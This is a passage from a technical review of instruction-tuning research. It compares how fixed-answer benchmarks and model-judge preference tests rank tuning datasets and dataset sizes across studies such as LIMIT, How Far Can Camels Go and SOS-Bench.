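Part of the fall may also come from how the answers are phrased. F1 measures word overlap between a reply and the reference answer, so a full sentence can score lower than a name alone. On DROP, the model tuned on demonstrations scored about 12 points below GPT-3 when neither had examples. With four example passages and their questions in the prompt, it scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Supervised tuning had apparently changed how the model answered by default, but not its ability to answer such questions. With the examples, InstructGPT recovered to 33.3, while the model trained without the extra pretraining text recovered to only 27.8.

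The labellers also noted whether each reply obeyed explicit constraints in the request, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less". This is an early version of the constraint measure, in which a person checks the reply instead of a program. When results were pooled across model sizes, the models trained by reinforcement learning obeyed more often than GPT-3, so the constraint and preference results agree. Ouyang and colleagues noticed more failures when a request combined several constraints or asked for a certain number of sentences.

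### One base model and twelve tuning datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, ran a more systematic comparison. They tuned a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets, all converted to one chat format. They gave each model five tests with fixed answers: MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, a multilingual reading test and a programming test. To measure preference, they used the first version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each reply with one from OpenAI's DaVinci003.

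The table gives some of their results. Flan V2 is a later, larger version of the FLAN collection, and the chain-of-thought data are academic tasks with written reasoning. Open Assistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and ShareGPT contains conversations that chatbot users chose to share. The "mean" column is the plain average of the five fixed-answer tests.

| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean of five tests | AlpacaEval win rate |
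|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 33.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 24.3 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-thought tasks | 44.2 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 42.9 | 56.5 |

Of the 12 datasets, Flan V2 gave the best score on MMLU and the worst on AlpacaEval. It led Open Assistant by 7 points on MMLU but trailed it by 55 on AlpacaEval. The base model was the same in each case, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the reversal.

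But a dataset can do well on both measures. ShareGPT had the highest win rate of all and came within 1.3 points of Flan V2 on MMLU. Across the 12 datasets, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.1, so a dataset's rank on one measure barely helps predict its rank on the other.

The choice of benchmark matters too. Flan V2's advantage over ShareGPT on MMLU turns into a disadvantage of 7 points on GSM8K and 17 on the programming test, and ShareGPT is slightly ahead on the average of all five. Super-NaturalInstructions raised the MMLU score by 7 points, but lowered the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 4.0. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that tuning data with little written reasoning made the model forget some of its habit of reasoning step by step. (They used only 200 GSM8K questions, so differences of a few points there may be chance.)

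Examples in the prompt reduce some of the gains from tuning, as they did for FLAN's base model. With no examples, tuning on Flan V2 raised the MMLU score by 8.3 points and tuning on ShareGPT raised it by 7.0. With five examples, the gains were 4.8 and 1.3. The Open Assistant model scored one point higher than the untuned model when neither had examples, and almost ten points lower when both did. Adding examples to the prompt could therefore provide most of ShareGPT's apparent gain in academic knowledge without tuning.

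### Changing the base model

The measures agreed much better when Wang, Ivison and colleagues kept the tuning data fixed and changed the base model. They tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on the mixture of seven datasets.

| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 34.8 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 48.6 |
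| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The four models rank in the same order on both measures, apart from a small reversal between OPT and Pythia. Since all four had the same tuning, the results on both measures support the pretraining side. They also suggest that the choice of measure matters more when researchers compare tuning datasets than when they compare base models with very different pretraining.

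When GPT-4 judged the answers, a smaller model with good tuning data could still score higher than a larger one. The 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model won 70.5 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while a 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the mixture won 61.8 per cent. On MMLU, the larger model scored higher, by 59.2 to 49.3.

Tuning also helped small models more than large ones on the benchmarks. The mixture raised the MMLU score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by 13.3 points and that of the 65-billion-parameter version by only 0.5. Wang, Ivison and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does little for abilities that are already strong in the base model. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect this pattern. The experiment cannot show whether the pattern also holds for preference, because the researchers did not test untuned LLaMA on AlpacaEval. They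 explained that it could barely follow instructions without special prompting.

### Unique tokens and human ratings

Reply length seems to explain why GPT-4 ranked the datasets so differently from MMLU. For the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in a model's replies. The models learned their reply length from their data, and ShareGPT's responses are on average more than eleven times as long as Flan V2's.

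As a check, the researchers wrote a dummy judge that ignores the request and always picks the reply with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's but followed them closely, with an R² of 0.91. This means the rule could statistically account for about nine-tenths of the variation in GPT-4's win rates.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 merely counts tokens, because it does well on many other tasks. Longer and more varied replies may also be more useful, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations. AlpacaEval did not yet correct for length, so the size of ShareGPT's lead over Flan V2 is uncertain, but a correction seems unlikely to remove the whole 67-point gap.

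Human judgments differed somewhat from GPT-4's. Eighteen researchers and students read replies to 332 instructions and marked each one acceptable if it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They also chose the more helpful reply in each pair. On a sample of 119 items, two annotators agreed 84 per cent of the time about acceptability but 72 per cent about which reply was more helpful, with ties counted as in LIMA's agreement test.

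The annotators' ratings mostly matched the other results. They ranked ChatGPT above the 65-billion-parameter model tuned on the full mixture, and that model above the 7-billion-parameter version. The exception was a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on datasets written by people, which include Flan V2. GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 43.4 per cent and gave the 7-billion-parameter mixture model 48.6 per cent, but the annotators found the larger model's replies acceptable more often. A plain, correct reply can be acceptable and still lose a comparison based on style. But the judge and the question both differed, so the comparison cannot show which caused the disagreement.

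### LIMIT and the thousand random examples

The third experiment controlled for dataset size. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tuned MPT-30B, an open base model from MosaicML, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or the 56,200 in Instruct-v3. Instruct-v3 has many academic-style tasks, such as questions about a long passage, mathematics problems and database queries. They also drew a random sample of 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3, so that they could compare two small datasets of different kinds, and a small and a large dataset of the same kind.

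The fixed-answer scores come from 34 benchmarks in five categories, each adjusted so that guessing earns zero. The preference scores come from GPT-4, which compared replies to LIMA's 300 test prompts and could not call a tie. The win rates below are against the LIMA-tuned model. The column for the other four categories is a plain average of the published scores.

| Tuning data for MPT-30B | All five categories | Reading comprehension | Other four categories | Win rate against LIMA |
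|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 48.4 | 41.5 | not tested |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 43.9 | 45.6 | 43.5 | – |
| Instruct-v3, 1,000 random examples | 46.6 | 58.2 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Instruct-v3, all 56,200 examples | 46.1 | 60.2 | 42.6 | 39.3 |
| LIMA plus the 1,000 random examples | 45.2 | 51.2 | 43.7 | 46.7 |

GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the one tuned on all of Instruct-v3 60.7 per cent of the time, but the Instruct-v3 model had the higher benchmark average. The model tuned on the mixture scored within a point of the full Instruct-v3 model on the benchmarks and nearly matched the LIMA model on preference. With 7-billion-parameter models and a different task-style dataset, GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on the mixture to the one tuned on LIMA alone 65.1 per cent of the time.

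The reversal on benchmarks depends entirely on reading comprehension. Instruct-v3 has many reading exercises, and the model tuned on it led by almost 15 points in that category. In the other four categories taken together, the LIMA model was about a point ahead. Answer format may explain part of the reading gap, since one of the reading tests requires the exact answer and training on LIMA encourages long replies.

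Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's own test set, in case LIMA had won on preference only because the earlier prompts resembled its training data. GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models. At 30 billion parameters, it even preferred the model trained on LIMA alone to the one trained on the mixture 66.9 per cent of the time. So the scoring method mattered even for task-style requests. The LIMA models' replies were longer and used more bullet points. Jha and colleagues did not analyse length, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply have preferred replies like these.

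### Whether little data suffices

In LIMIT, a model tuned on a random 1,000 task-style examples did as well on the benchmarks as one tuned on the full 56,200. But judges preferred it to a LIMA-tuned model in only 20.5 per cent of comparisons, while the model tuned on the full set won 39.3 per cent against the same opponent. If the measure alone decided how much tuning data a model needs, the results should be close to the reverse, with the small dataset looking sufficient to judges and insufficient on benchmarks.

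Jha and colleagues conclude that the composition of a dataset matters more than its size. This is a fair reading of the benchmark results, but it needs qualifying for the preference results, where composition mattered a great deal but size also seems to have helped within one kind of data. The team trained each model only once per dataset because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary by chance.

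The benchmark result is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The full Instruct-v3 dataset raised the average only from 42.9 to 46.1, so a small dataset had little improvement to match. Only reading comprehension rose substantially, by 9.8 points with 1,000 examples and 11.8 with the full dataset. That is better evidence that a small dataset can work nearly as well as a large one.

### Why these benchmarks do not test held-out tasks

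Neither of the 2023 experiments measured held-out-task accuracy, and MMLU is not a substitute for it. Jha and colleagues trained on reading exercises and then tested reading, and they describe the Instruct examples as "in-domain" for their benchmarks. Better scores on those tests are therefore not evidence that a model can do a new kind of task. FLAN's developers tested for that by leaving a type of task out of tuning.

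MMLU has a different limitation, which is that it mostly tests facts a model must have learned in pretraining. Its questions cover 57 academic subjects, from elementary to professional level. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that instruction tuning will produce only a small gain on MMLU, but such a result is weak evidence against the multitask-tuning view, which is about doing unfamiliar tasks on request, not learning new facts. A large gain is equally hard to interpret, because a model can improve by learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

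Preference tests don't hold out whole types of request either. InstructGPT was tested on prompts from new customers, but they asked for the same sorts of things as the customers whose prompts were in its training data. A direct test of the multitask-tuning view would leave one type of request, such as summarising, out of tuning and then score the model on it by both accuracy and preference.

### Repetitions on newer base models

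The results of the closest later experiment are less clear. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo, on 1,000 random examples from each of ten datasets. They report mainly on ten of the base models, which they scored on ten fixed-answer tests and two preference-style tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

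Tuning on FLAN data lowered scores on most tests, but not on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test whose training questions are part of the FLAN data. Tuning on LIMA did not bring large gains compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, two chatbot-style datasets that generally helped. So neither side's favourite dataset did especially well on these models.

The result for FLAN conflicts with the MMLU result in the 2023 experiment, where Flan V2 came first. At least three differences could explain this. The newer base models were stronger, the training sets had 1,000 examples instead of 100,000, and Harada and colleagues used only a small part of the FLAN collection, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. Their experiment therefore does not show that broad academic tuning has stopped working.

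Their results on the amount of data agree with LIMIT's benchmark scores. They also tuned three base models on 20,000 examples and found no consistent advantage over 1,000. The best predictor of improvement was the probability the base model already assigned to the tuning text, and more probable text tended to help more. This fits the elicitation reading, though the correlation cannot rule out that the model also learned something new.

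*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, a more recent paper, found that two measures gave opposite results on newer models. It compares Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models tuned on selected parts of a dataset with the same models tuned on all of it. In pairwise comparisons, where 1.00 means equal to the full dataset, subsets chosen by the paper's method scored between 1.17 and 1.31, and subsets chosen by four earlier methods also beat the full dataset. A developer who looked only at these scores would discard most of the data, but selected subsets did worse than the full dataset on IFEval.

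Changing the base model can change how datasets rank, even when the tests stay the same. *OpenDataArena* (2025) compares datasets by tuning two generations of Qwen models on them under identical settings. MiroMind-M1, a mathematical reasoning dataset, ranked third in mathematics for both generations, but its overall rank rose from 17th on Qwen2.5 to 2nd on Qwen3. For the same reason, findings about LLaMA from 2023 may not carry over to current models.

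Results also vary with training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) compares LIMA with the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca, using the same Llama-2 base model and a range of settings that researchers often choose arbitrarily. Only some of the settings gave a consistent and conclusive winner on all three test sets. Several datasets in the 2023 experiments are only a few points apart, so different settings might reverse their order even under the same measure.

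## How much tuning data is enough by each measure

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model, and researchers can test this. LIMA's grades stayed level as the data grew 16-fold, which seemed to confirm it, but those grades came from a model judge. Scores on mathematics and constraint tests often keep rising well after judges' grades have nearly leveled off.

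How much data is enough depends partly on whether "enough" means enough for most of the available improvement or for all of it. Two papers from September 2026 describe rather similar curves in opposite terms, and both descriptions are fair. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a score of 13.7 for an untuned model, 20.2 after 1,000 examples and 22.8 after 9,625. It concludes that the curve had not levelled off, though about 70 per cent of the gain came from the first tenth of the data. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B to extract the points on which texts agree, differ or conflict. The first quarter of the data brought most of the improvement and the rest brought only modest gains, and the paper stresses how little data the model needed.

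### Early growth on three kinds of score

In an early comparison, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on amounts ranging from 1/256 to all of each of three datasets. Accuracy on GSM8K rose with the amount of mathematics data at every model size. Programming scores were erratic for the two smaller models and rose fairly steadily for the largest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the replies, most of the improvement came with the first thousand or so ShareGPT conversations, and scores then rose only slowly.

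Dong and colleagues read the MT-Bench result as support for LIMA. But they tested mathematics on models tuned on mathematics and conversation on models tuned on conversations, so the training data changed along with the measure. The contrast may reflect how hard the two skills are to teach as much as how the tests score them.

Scores on held-out tasks can also jump early, although the multitask-tuning view relies on them. He, Ding and colleagues (*The Right Time Matters*, 2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on held-out tasks at short intervals. Its ROUGE and exact-match scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within ten training steps, or 160 examples. The loss on those tasks, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model, reached its lowest point within 50 steps. The same happened with T0's data and a small version of FLAN's.

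This counts against the view that small datasets are enough only when judges do the scoring. It is weaker evidence against the multitask-tuning view itself, because 160 examples drawn at random from that collection would cover well over a hundred tasks. Kung and Peng's results also suggest that much of an early jump like this comes from learning which answers are allowed.

The number of examples a model needs also depends on their order. When He and colleagues grouped the training data by task, the loss on some unseen tasks stayed high for hundreds of steps and then fell suddenly. They found that it fell when the model reached examples that closely resembled the test items, so what looks like general learning may depend on a few such examples.

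### A power law on four tasks

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx made the best-known case against the corollary in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They tuned base models from the Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral families on one task at a time, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), answering questions that require combining two facts (SubQA), programming (HumanEval+) and following instructions with verifiable constraints (IFEval). Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion.

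They found that scores followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2<sup>1/b</sup>, so a larger b means a flatter curve. The figures below use the published constants for Llama-3-8B. IFEval appears twice because the researchers tried two training sets for it: Conifer, whose requests contain lists of constraints, and Dolly, whose requests are mostly plain questions.

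| Task | b | Relative gain from doubling the data | Fitted score, 100 examples | Fitted score, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 9.5% | 35.5 | 48.0 |
| Two-step questions | 7.77 | 9.3% | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| IFEval, Conifer data | 11.90 | 6.0% | 45.7 | 55.5 |
| IFEval, Dolly data | 21.12 | 3.3% | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Programming | 23.43 | 3.0% | 33.0 | 36.4 |

None of these curves had levelled off at 1,000 examples, which counts against the strong version of the corollary. With all 7,500 mathematics examples, the fitted score is about 62. A supporter of the hypothesis could point out that 100 examples are enough to reach more than half that score.

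The score grows more slowly than the term "power law" may suggest. Each doubling of the number of examples raises the score by the same percentage but requires twice as many additional examples as the last. The formula also has no plateau. It predicts a perfect mathematics score at about 280,000 examples and more than 100 per cent after that, so it can only describe the range that the researchers tested. Even within that range, the fit is loose in places. The Llama-3-8B model tuned on 1,000 two-step questions scored 36 per cent, eight points above the curve, on a test with only 100 questions.

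In all three families, IFEval scores rose more slowly with data than mathematics scores did. Tuning on Conifer's constrained requests helped more than tuning on Dolly's plain ones. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data, but Conifer also resembles IFEval far more closely than Dolly does.

Their comparison of model sizes favours the pretraining side. The curves for different base models did not cross, so the model that was better before tuning stayed better after it. By the published constants, Llama-3-70B would score about 53 with 100 mathematics examples, and the 8-billion-parameter version would need well over 1,000 to match it. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples would add about 15 points for the larger model and 13 for the smaller. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that pretraining prepares a model to learn more from tuning, which both sides could accept.

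### A thousand examples, scored twice

They also compared two small datasets by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task in question. GPT-4o then judged the two models' replies to the test questions in pairs, using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
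|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model tuned on LIMA's thousand examples, even though it got about six in seven answers wrong. A thousand examples were therefore plenty by preference but far too few by accuracy. The base model, dataset size and test questions were the same for both measures, so this is among the clearest cases where the conclusion depends on the measure.

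On the two-step questions, however, the judge and the accuracy score agreed, so the judge does not always prefer a chatty style. The unusual layout of the task model's replies may partly explain the mathematics result. That model had learned to write short sub-questions, each followed by a calculation, and then a row of hash signs and a number. The LIMA model was never trained on this layout, so the scoring program may have missed some of its final answers, which would also have lowered its accuracy score.

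### Which errors disappear first

If tuning mostly teaches format, later examples should improve a model little. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama-3 models tuned on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full dataset. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting and reasoning errors, and checked mathematics answers for arithmetic errors as well. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

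Format errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew. This suggests why LIMA's curve was flat and the mathematics curve was not. A measure that depends mainly on format stops improving after about 100 examples, while accuracy keeps rising.

The paper supports this with r², the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for. For Llama-3-8B, the r² between total mistakes and reasoning errors was 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 in two-step questions. The r² between total mistakes and format errors was 0.93 and 0.83, respectively.

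These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. They apparently come from four versions of one model, and 0.93 is a very high value. GPT-4o looked for reasoning errors only in answers that were already wrong, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains a faulty step. The counts of wrong answers and reasoning errors would therefore fall together whatever the tuning had taught the model. The order in which the errors disappeared is better evidence.

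Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add knowledge. They wrote two-step questions about 100 events that took place after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They tuned one copy of the model on older two-step questions, left another untuned, and then trained both on the new facts. The tuned copy scored 55 and the untuned copy 37. The researchers conclude that tuning for reasoning helps a model learn new facts. But the tuned copy already led by 27 to 12 before either was trained on the new facts, so its lead grew only from 15 points to 18. When the prompt supplied the relevant fact instead, the scores were 71 and 34. Tuning seems to have helped the model use facts in the prompt much more than it helped the model store new ones.

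### Dataset size in SOS-Bench

The experiments so far enlarged one dataset at a time. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared many different datasets, mainly using versions of Llama-3-8B that other developers had tuned and published. Their test collection, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing benchmarks, with about 152,000 questions in total, all with known right answers. It gives separate scores for instruction following, safety and world knowledge, which here also covers mathematics, programming and reasoning. The instruction-following score comes from IFEval and a section of LiveBench, a regularly updated test.

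For comparison, Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard, a preference test with 500 prompts in which a model judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4. As the supervised tuning set grew, scores rose on all three parts of SOS-Bench, most of all for instruction following, but they did not rise on Arena-Hard. Contrary to LIMA, Feuer and colleagues conclude that the size of the dataset and the variety of its prompts predict results better than the method used to select the data.

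A similar split appears when developers add preference optimisation. The table shows the results of DPO on about 60,000 preference pairs after supervised tuning on three datasets.

| Supervised data | Examples | Instruction following before DPO | Change after DPO | Arena-Hard before DPO | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 330,000 | 43.8 | +0.7 | 4.3 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 36.6 | +1.9 | 18.0 | +22.8 |
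| UltraChat | 200,000 | 41.4 | −2.0 | 9.2 | +4.6 |

With Magpie, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score but hardly changed instruction following as measured by constraints. All three changes in instruction following were smaller than the margin of error, about 3.5 points either way. A developer who checked only constraints would therefore miss the large improvement on Arena-Hard. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

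In the same table, size alone explains the scores poorly. Magpie is the largest of the three datasets and has the lowest instruction-following score before DPO, while UltraChat is less than half as large and scores almost five points higher. Similarly, a model tuned on 1.9 million FLAN examples averaged 34.1 on a group of language tasks, while one tuned on 106,000 examples written by people averaged 35.2. Feuer and colleagues attribute such cases to the variety of the prompts. But large public datasets also tend to be newer and to contain responses from stronger models, and comparing finished datasets cannot separate these factors from size. A cleaner design would draw samples of increasing size from one mixture, as Raghavendra and colleagues did.

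Using other people's models is a problem because their training settings are often unknown. Feuer and colleagues trained some models themselves and checked them against published versions tuned on the same data. They describe the results as quite similar, and on average they are, but on LiveBench's instruction-following section their UltraChat model scored 43.6 and the published one 31.4. That 12-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between datasets. When they added models based on Mistral-7B, the overall trends stayed the same, but the correlations with dataset size weakened on all four measures.

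The paper's result also conflicts with some controlled experiments. In LIMIT, models tuned on 1,000 random examples did as well on benchmarks as models tuned on all 56,200, and Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000. But both studies mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, where Feuer and colleagues found smaller gains than on instruction following.

### What the judge was scoring

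Feuer and colleagues looked for the reason in how model judges score replies. They asked the judges to rate each reply on five criteria and then give an overall score. Across four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

Style and correctness both correlate highly with the verdicts, but the criteria overlap heavily. In the paper's statistical analysis, a single underlying factor, labelled quality, accounts for much of the variation in style, completeness and correctness. A judge that likes a reply may rate it well on every criterion. The correlations therefore cannot show that style caused the verdicts.

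A second experiment changed the replies and kept the judge's instructions the same. The researchers altered every reply from the model tuned on Magpie with DPO in one way and measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to the replies | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

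This is better evidence, because only the replies changed. Making a reply curt or rude lowered the score several times as much as making it false. The comparison is still uneven. In the published example, the false version reverses one line of a long plan for building a chatbot, so that it recommends inconsistent formatting, while the sarcastic version mocks the user throughout. A judge, or a person, might overlook the reversed line but could hardly miss the sarcasm. The judge was also GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model than the benchmark's usual one.

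The pattern holds for more than one judge. Feuer and colleagues correlated eight leading models' scores on two preference tests with their scores on two collections of fixed-answer tests, LiveBench and HELM.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both fixed-answer) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (both preference) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
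| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Tests of the same type agree with each other more than with tests of the other type. Human votes on Chatbot Arena agree with the fixed-answer tests more than Arena-Hard's model judge does, which suggests that the judge adds bias. With only eight models, one unusual result could change any of these numbers a lot.

### Choosing a smaller set

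LIMA used a thousand carefully chosen examples and did not claim that any thousand would do, so a fair test of the corollary should compare a well-chosen small set with a large one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, published in April 2026, makes this comparison. Its method places one training example in a model's prompt and measures how much easier this makes related instructions. It then keeps the most helpful 10 per cent, leaving out near-duplicates.

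Every selected subset beat the full data on the preference measure, a result that a supporter of the hypothesis would welcome. For Llama-3.1-8B on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, the winning score peaked at 15 per cent of the data and fell slightly at 20 per cent. Many fixed-answer scores also rose. When tuned on the selected 10 per cent of the same dataset, the model scored 63.5 on MMLU and 55.2 on GSM8K, compared with 61.8 and 47.5 when tuned on the full set.

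The order reversed on IFEval. The full set beat the subsets chosen by the new method and four earlier ones in all four combinations of two base models and two datasets. Its lead over the best subset ranged from one or two points to more than six. With Llama-3.1-8B and Alpaca-GPT4, the full set scored 48.8 and the best subset 42.4. The paper concludes that, compared with other abilities, instruction following depends more on broad coverage and less on the quality of individual examples.

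The choice of dataset can reverse a result even when the measure stays the same, so the division is not simply between constraint tests and everything else. With the other dataset, WizardLM, the full set also beat the new method on GSM8K by about three points for both base models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had the higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as well, 14.8 against 13.1.

The experiment also does not show that size itself caused the IFEval result. It did not include a random 10 per cent sample on that test, so the cause may instead be that the selection methods discarded requests with strict formats. If so, a different 10 per cent might have done nearly as well as the full set. *LIMA* gives some reason to take this seriously, since six structured examples were enough to fix its model's trouble with requested headings. Still, none of the five methods found such a subset, and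 the result agrees with SOS-Bench, where instruction following also gained most from larger datasets.

### Why a rising curve does not settle the dispute

Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to imply that a few examples should "saturate" a model's performance, meaning that more would add nothing. *LIMA* made the weaker claim that a small set of examples would be enough to tune a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that some tasks may need a lot of information to reach a very high score, so slow improvement at high scores is compatible with pretraining having supplied most of the ability.

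An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that every problem on a mathematics test takes five steps, and that a base model can already do each kind of step but gets only 80 per cent of them right. It solves a problem only if all five steps are right, so its score is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 per cent. If tuning raises the success rate per step to 90 and then 95 per cent, the score rises to 59 and then 77 per cent. Accuracy more than doubles and reasoning errors keep falling, although the model has learned no new kind of step. A judge who mainly checks whether replies set out their steps clearly might see no change.

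The same curve of accuracy against amount of tuning could also come from a model that began with no method for some problems and learned one. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the base model could do with examples in its prompt, or with many attempts at each problem. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the model may have stopped learning or may have reached the measure's maximum score.

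If this reply means that neither a steep curve nor a flat one can count against the hypothesis, then LIMA's flat curve is not evidence for it either. To make the hypothesis testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what score a model tuned on a small dataset should reach, and on which tasks.

The horizontal axis, dataset size, can also mislead. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on every dataset for three passes, so larger datasets also meant more weight updates. By their published settings, the smaller models received about 150 updates with 100 mathematics examples and about 1,400 with all 7,500. Some of the improvement credited to new examples may come from the extra updates.

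Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the number of distinct examples while holding the number of updates fixed. They trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model on long worked solutions and tested it on AIME competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. On this evidence, a small dataset can look inadequate only because the model was trained on it for too few passes.

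But repetition can damage other abilities, and the apparent damage depends on the measure. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tuned models on narrower tasks and varied the number of passes. A judge's score for the task itself rose and then held steady. In ten of twelve settings with larger datasets, IFEval scores fell between one pass and four, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues saw no extra forgetting from repetition, perhaps because their examples came from a broad mixture that included instruction following.

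After a single pass through the large dataset, the model finished only 24 per cent of its replies within the length limit, and after 32 passes through a smaller one it finished 89 per cent. An unfinished reply has no final answer to mark, which suggests that much of the gain in accuracy came with learning to finish. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained the model only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. It did about as well as when trained on correct ones, scoring 40.0 against 37.3 on the 2024 AIME and 29.3 against 23.4 on GPQA. They suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and so given better practice. Even so, a model that improves this much from wrong solutions probably did not learn its mathematics from them. The result fits the elicitation reading, though Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on worked reasoning in midtraining, so the ability need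 not have come from ordinary web text.

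## Whether the measures reflect separate abilities

When judges prefer one model but another scores higher on an accuracy test, the two measures may reflect different abilities. Or both may measure the same ability imprecisely, in which case the conflict is mostly due to error or bias. Several research groups have looked for the abilities behind benchmark scores using factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists developed for intelligence tests. Different groups found one, three or eight abilities, depending partly on which models and tests they included.

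### How factor analysis works

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that score well in one column also tend to score well in another, the two tests may depend on a shared ability. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for all such patterns at once. With k factors, it assumes that model i's score on test j is

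$$y_{ij} = b_j + \lambda_{j1}\theta_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jk}\theta_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here b<sub>j</sub> is the average score on test j, and θ<sub>i1</sub> is model i's level on the first factor. The loading of test j on that factor, λ<sub>j1</sub>, is how much the score rises when the factor rises by one unit. The last term, ε<sub>ij</sub>, is the part of the score that no factor explains, such as the effect of an unusual answer format.

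Researchers usually rescale the scores and factors so that each has a standard deviation of 1. If the factors are also uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. Suppose there is only one factor, and a mathematics test has a loading of 0.9 on it and a coding test has a loading of 0.8. The factor explains 81 per cent of the variance in mathematics scores and 64 per cent in coding scores, and the two tests should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. In practice, a program estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

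Factor analysis depends partly on judgement. The researcher chooses how many factors to keep, and other sets of factors always fit the scores equally well. Most researchers pick the set in which each test loads heavily on only one or two factors, then name each factor after its highest-loading tests. The name "instruction following" is therefore an interpretation of a pattern in the scores.

### A separate factor for constraints

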